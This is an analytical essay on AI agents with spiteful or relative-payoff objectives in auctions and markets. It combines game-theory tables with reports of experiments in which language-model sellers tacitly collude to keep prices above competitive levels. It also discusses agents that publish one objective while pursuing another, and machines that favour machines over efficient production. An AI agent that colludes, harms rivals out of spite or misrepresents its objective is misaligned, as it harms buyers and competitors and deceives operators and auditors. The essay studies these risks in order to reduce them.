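Suppose A values an item at 5 and faces one rival, B, in a second-price auction. In the first condition, A knows only that B bids his value, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12. In the second, A knows that B has bid 10. In the third, A knows that B's bid is 10, but the bid comes from a recording and nobody receives B's surplus. The table shows how different goals and errors would affect A's bid.

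| What guides A's bid | B's bid unknown | B has bid 10 | B has bid 10, but nobody receives his surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit | 5 | Anything below 10 | Anything below 10 |
| Own profit minus 0.1 times B's | 5.64 | Just under 10 | Anything below 10 |
| Own profit minus B's | 8.50 | Just under 10 | Anything below 10 |
| Own profit plus 1 for winning | 6 | Anything below 10 | Anything below 10 |
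| A habit of bidding 10% below value | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

The comparison between the last two columns is the most useful. A selfish bidder might choose 9.99 because it loses nothing by doing so, but unlike a spiteful bidder, it has no reason to choose it more often when B receives the surplus. The first column gives an idea of how strong the spite is, because overbidding is risky when B's bid is unknown.

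Researchers should run every condition with at least three instructions: maximize your own profit, win the auction, and maximize your profit minus your rival's. Only the first can show whether a model bids spitefully without being asked, while the third would show whether it can work out a spiteful bid when told to. Before the auction, researchers should also have each model calculate both bidders' payoffs for a few pairs of bids, to identify models that misunderstand the payment rule.

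The test should use many different values instead of repeating the same question. About 40% of the second-price plans that Zhu and colleagues collected were exact duplicates of another plan by the same model in the same situation, so thousands of responses can contain much less evidence than one would expect from their number. A range of values would also help separate spite from joy of winning, because only spiteful overbids should shrink as A's value approaches 12.

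## What the theory predicts for markets of relative-payoff AI agents

Researchers have mostly told their AI agents to earn a profit, so predictions about agents that try to beat their rivals have to come from theory. Each prediction in the table depends on an assumption that could fail.

| Prediction | Assumption behind it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Auction prices rise, and rise more in second-price than in first-price auctions | Bidders are equally spiteful and have independent private values | Losing bids stay the same when nobody receives the winner's surplus |
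| The item sometimes goes to a bidder who values it less | Some bidders are more spiteful than others | Wrong winners are no more common in mixed pairs than in matched ones |
| In an open auction, a loser who knows the winner's value pushes the price close to it | The loser is sure that the winner will stay in | Losing bids stay the same after bidders learn each other's values |
| Where firms choose output or prices, prices fall and buyers gain | Firms resent each other, not their customers, and none leaves the market | Prices are no lower than among profit-maximizing agents in the same market |
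| Collusion fails as α approaches 1 | Each agent cares about its lead over its rivals and little else | Agents with α = 1 keep prices high for long periods |

The size of these effects depends on α. In the earlier two-bidder example, second-price revenue rises by two-thirds if both bidders have α = 1, but only by a sixth if both have α = 0.1.

The seller gains from spite in these auctions. When agents bid to supply something, the buyer gains instead. A company that gives a job to the lowest bidder and pays the second-lowest bid will pay less if losing agents bid below their own costs to reduce the winner's profit.

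It also matters whom the agent wants to beat. Suppose a seller's agent can supply an item at a cost of 5 and a buyer's agent values it at 10. Selfish agents can agree on any price between 5 and 10. If each agent subtracts α = 0.1 times the other's gain from its own, the range shrinks to between 5.45 and 9.55. At α = 1 they can agree only on 7.50, and at any higher α they cannot trade. *On Trade in Bilateral Oligopolies with Altruistic and Spiteful Agents* (2018) gives examples with several traders on each side in which no equilibrium with trade exists, even though the gains from trade are high. An operator who tells an agent to "come out ahead" should therefore specify whether that means ahead of competitors or ahead of customers.

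### When spite spreads

Operators will replace agents that do badly, so the spread of spite depends on how operators measure success. The table below shows what an agent earns for itself, calculated from the models in earlier sections, not measured in real agents. Agents are either selfish or fully spiteful (α = 1), meet in random pairs, and recognise each other's type. Values in the second-price auction are uniform between 0 and 1, and the output market is the earlier Cournot example.

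| Agent | Auction, selfish rival | Auction, spiteful rival | Output market, selfish rival | Output market, spiteful rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1/6 | 1/24 | 16 | 9 |
| Spiteful | 1/8 | 1/18 | 18 | 0 |

In the auction, a spiteful agent earns 1/24 less than a selfish one would against a selfish rival, and 1/72 more against a spiteful rival. The loss is three times the gain, so if operators keep the agents that earn the most, spite spreads when more than three-quarters of the population is spiteful and dies out below that share.

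The gain of 1/72 arises because the rival bids differently against each type. A spiteful bidder with a value of 0 bids 1/2 against a selfish rival but only 1/3 against a spiteful one. Against a given rival bid, no bid earns more than a bid equal to one's value. If agents could not recognise each other, both types would therefore face the same bids, truthful bidding would earn the most, and spite would die out from any starting point.

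In the output market, spiteful agents do well while they are rare, because selfish rivals produce less in response to them, but they do badly against each other. If x is the spiteful share of the population, the two types earn the same when 2(1 − x) = 9x, so the share settles at 2/11, or about 18%. Average profit is then 14.7 and average buyers' surplus is 35.9, compared with 16 and 32 when all agents are selfish.

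If operators instead keep the agents with the largest average lead over their opponents, spiteful agents take over both markets. A spiteful agent leads a selfish one by 1/12 in the auction and by 9 in the output market, while agents of the same type tie on average. In any mixture of types, the spiteful agents' average lead exceeds the selfish agents' by exactly these amounts. Once all agents are spiteful, each earns 1/18 in the auction, a third of what it would earn if all were selfish, and nothing in the output market. Spiteful agents don't need to recognize their opponents, since an agent with α = 1 already maximizes its expected lead.

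However, the operator has to compare total profits over many auctions, because overbidding affects those totals but not how often the spiteful bidder earns more than a selfish rival. In any single auction between them, she earns more only if she has the higher value, which happens half the time, just as it would if she were selfish.

Many copies of one model could make the three-quarters threshold easier to cross. If a vendor's model runs four-fifths of the bidders, one update that makes it spiteful puts the whole market above the threshold. An operator who then switched back alone would earn 1/15 on average instead of 5/72, which is slightly more, even though everyone would earn 1/6 if they all switched together. According to *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012), more altruism can only raise a group's total payoff or leave it unchanged if the equilibrium is stable, so a group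 cannot gain from becoming more spiteful. (The group here is the agents alone. Buyers may gain.)

### Objectives that rivals can read

The results for absolute earnings depend on agents knowing each other's objectives. Possajennikov (1999), in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, found that spite can be stable in many games when preferences are visible, but that only selfish preferences are stable when preferences are hidden. People can rarely prove what they want, but an AI operator might come closer to proving what its agent wants by publishing the agent's instructions or letting competitors test a copy.

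Disclosure can favor goodwill as well as spite. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton) gives a formula, also due to Possajennikov, for the weight on a rival's payoff that is stable when every weight is possible and visible. In the Cournot example, the formula gives a spite coefficient of 1/3, the same as owners chose for their managers. Each firm earns 13.5 instead of 16, and buyers gain.

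In the earlier example of price competition, the formula gives a weight of 1/3 with the opposite sign, so each agent values its rival's profit. Prices rise from 4 to 4.50, profits rise from 32 to 33.75, and buyers are worse off. A rule that disclosed agents' objectives to competitors could therefore lower prices where firms compete on output and raise them where firms compete on price. Most experiments with AI sellers involve price competition.

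DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that simpler rules can compete with preferences. An agent that always produces 6 gets the same response from a selfish rival as one that wants to win. If agents are penalized for complexity, the only stable strategy in a single game is to play the selfish equilibrium, an output of 4 here. In their simulations, preferences such as spite become stable again when agents play many different games and the penalty for each game-specific setting is large enough. A general-purpose model that works in many markets seems closer to this many-game case, though the simulations were meant to explain evolution, not AI development.

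Even a published objective may be false. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) warns that results based on visible preferences are vulnerable to mimics, which signal a preference and then act against it. The secret contract in the Cournot example, which raised A's profit from 18 to 20.25, would be a case of such mimicry. An operator could publish one prompt and run another, or publish the prompt it actually runs when the model has learned a different objective in training.

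Secrecy is a poor general remedy because it can create a problem separate from spite. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model firms that use AI in production, including the production of more AI. Machines that distort production in favor of machines can then displace those that serve efficient production. According to the abstract, reproduced by Marginal Revolution (2023), the only stable competitive equilibrium without perfect transparency "distorts consumption down to catastrophic levels". It may be better to show an agent's objective to its operator and an auditor but not to competitors, since spite gives an agent a strategic advantage only if its rivals know about it.

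### Inferring values, identical agents and shared owners

An agent that can work out a rival's value from past bids or public data can do much more harm with the same α. Suppose A knows B's value and spite coefficient in an English auction. She can then stay in until just before he would leave. With values from 0 to 12 and α = 0.1 for both, the average price would be about 7.64, compared with 4.67 when values are private. The winner would keep 0.36 on average instead of 3.33.

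Stronger spite lowers this price. At α = 1 it averages 6, because B would rather leave A with an overpriced item than keep bidding. So the quality of agents' information could matter more than the strength of their spite. This prediction applies to open auctions; in a sealed second-price auction, revealing the bidders' values may lower revenue.

Current agents may misjudge their rivals' valuations. Yao and colleagues found that agents who did not know these valuations assumed they were the same as their own. If a spiteful A valued the item at 5 and made this mistake, she would assume that B also valued it at 5 and see no surplus to take away. She would then bid 5, as a selfish bidder would. Telling her that B's value is 10 would reveal her spite, so a test that hides rivals' values could miss it.

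When agents have identical values, the winner makes no profit for a spiteful rival to reduce. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi et al., 2026) studies a market in which language-model agents buy a partly finished task, work on it and sell it to the next agent. If each agent has an exact clone, the top two bids are equal and the winner makes no profit. Agents with different costs and abilities can earn a profit, which keeps them in the market, but a spiteful rival can try to reduce it.

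Gemp and colleagues require truthful bids in their second-price auctions, so they do not test the effect of spite there. If agents chose their own bids, spiteful overbidding would make prices overstate the value of work done at earlier steps, and the platform might then reward the wrong agents. Even the mild spite that Aradhye and colleagues study can undermine truthful bidding, so a platform would need one of the protective rules described earlier.

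Shared ownership discourages spite. An owner of two competing firms wants to maximize their joint profit, which corresponds to α = −1, and the Cournot formula then gives the cartel output of 3 each. An investor with stakes in several competitors has the same motive, but weaker. Such owners would have good reason to remove a relative-payoff objective from their agents, at least in how those agents treat each other, and buyers would then lose the low prices.

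### Collusion as a counterweight

The strongest argument for relative-payoff agents is that they should be bad at colluding. This matters because several experiments have found that language models can keep prices above the competitive level without communicating.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly. Two patient agents charged about 22% more than the competitive price. The margin fell to 10% when one agent maximized only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its competitor. It rose to 36% with three sellers but fell to 3% with five. Pairing a large model with a smaller one left it at 21%, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

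*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested four cheap models from different companies in a market with four sellers. The table shows the share of the extra profit available from a perfect cartel that each model captured when it competed only with copies of itself.

| Model in all four firms | Share of the cartel's extra profit |
|---|---|
| Claude | 79% |
| Gemini | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 24% |
| GPT | None |

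Prices in the GPT market drifted so far above competitive levels that too many customers left. Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Mixed markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest price, were more collusive than their members' single-model markets, while those that included Claude were less collusive.

In Lee's market, the competitive price is 1.33 and the cartel price is 2.05. We calculate that if each agent maximized its own profit minus its rivals' average profit, the one-shot equilibrium price would be 1.25. Most of the possible benefit to buyers would therefore come from ending collusion, and little from pushing prices below the competitive level. An agent with this objective would also have a strong reason to leave a cartel. By cutting its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05, it would raise its own profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and lower each rival's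 to 0.08.

Selecting agents by profit rank might weaken collusion even if no agent is spiteful. In Lee's mixed markets, DeepSeek collected the most profit, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini held the price up, and its rivals sold more by charging slightly less. A developer who kept the top earner from a mixed market would choose DeepSeek, although four DeepSeek agents collude much less successfully than four Gemini agents. This is an inference from Lee's results, and newer or larger models may rank differently.

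What agents see and how they set prices may matter as much as their objective. *How language model agents reshape price competition* finds that agents which see past prices and set a new price every period can keep prices high. Agents that see only a summary, and choose a probability distribution over prices at longer intervals, move toward the competitive price when they face each other. A regulator could therefore lower prices by requiring the second setup, without making any agent spiteful.

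As noted earlier, mild spite does little to weaken a cartel. In the Cournot example, the cartel fails at α = 1, and if the firms then play the one-shot equilibrium, buyers' surplus rises from 18 to 72 and total surplus from 54 to 72. But both firms earn zero profit, so they would lose money if they had fixed costs, which the example leaves out. If one firm closes, the other will produce 6 on its own, and buyers' surplus will fall back to 18.

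Spite does most of its harm in other markets. In auctions, it can send items to the wrong bidder, drain rivals' budgets and, where losers pay, cost the bidders several times what the prize is worth. Strong spite may well help buyers in a collusive market more than it does harm elsewhere, but that doesn't justify giving the same objective to agents that bid in auctions.

### Would operators want spiteful agents?

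The simplest reason to doubt these predictions is that operators want profit and can tell their agents to pursue it. The available evidence supports this doubt, since GPT-5-mini, told to maximize its profit, bid almost exactly its value in second-price auctions. *The Selfish Machine* argues more broadly against assuming that competition will produce selfish AI, because people choose which systems to keep and may choose docile and unaggressive ones even in a ruthless market. It accepts that the danger would be grave if superintelligent systems reproduced and competed without human supervision.

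This is a good argument against expecting spite by default, but as with the managers' contracts, an owner who cares only about profit may still choose a spiteful agent if competitors can see the choice. Operators may also measure profit badly. An agent that finishes first among rivals in the same market looks successful, and its operator may not notice that everyone there is earning less.

Instructing agents not to collude can also fail. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested a small DeepSeek model in a market where the competitive price was 1.47 and the cartel price 1.93. The model charged 1.67 on average when told to maximize profit, but 1.90 when also told to avoid collusion, and it earned less at the higher price. This was probably confusion rather than better collusion, which should have raised profits. Stronger models may follow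 such instructions more reliably, but operators should check the resulting prices.

Researchers who study the risks of interacting AI systems have said more about collusion in markets than about spite. The most direct discussion of spite, *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in 2023, is mainly about destructive conflict between advanced systems. It suggests four ways in which training could produce spite:

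- Spite may make an agent's threats believable, so that others give way.
- Harming rivals may improve an agent's score when developers keep whichever agent does best.
- The agent may imitate spiteful behavior in human data.
- It may learn to punish in some situations and then do so in others where punishment serves no purpose.

The first two correspond to the output market and to selection by lead. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore proposes that developers select agents for absolute performance and remove training environments with strategic substitutes, such as Cournot competition.

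Developers who still want a ranking can change who plays whom. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld proposes splitting contestants into two groups. Each contestant plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own, so it cannot improve its rank by hurting an opponent. In the calculation above, bidders would then be selected by earnings instead of by lead, and a small number of spiteful bidders would again die out. One drawback is that each contestant meets about half as many opponents. The incentive to hurt opponents could also return if outsiders published a combined ranking.

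The Center on Long-Term Risk is unsure how much such measures would achieve. Developers want agents to punish cheating in some situations, and it is hard to tell useful punishment from spite. An agent that seems less spiteful may also get worse deals from its competitors. The Center expects this effect to be small, partly because competitors may not be able to see how spiteful an agent is.
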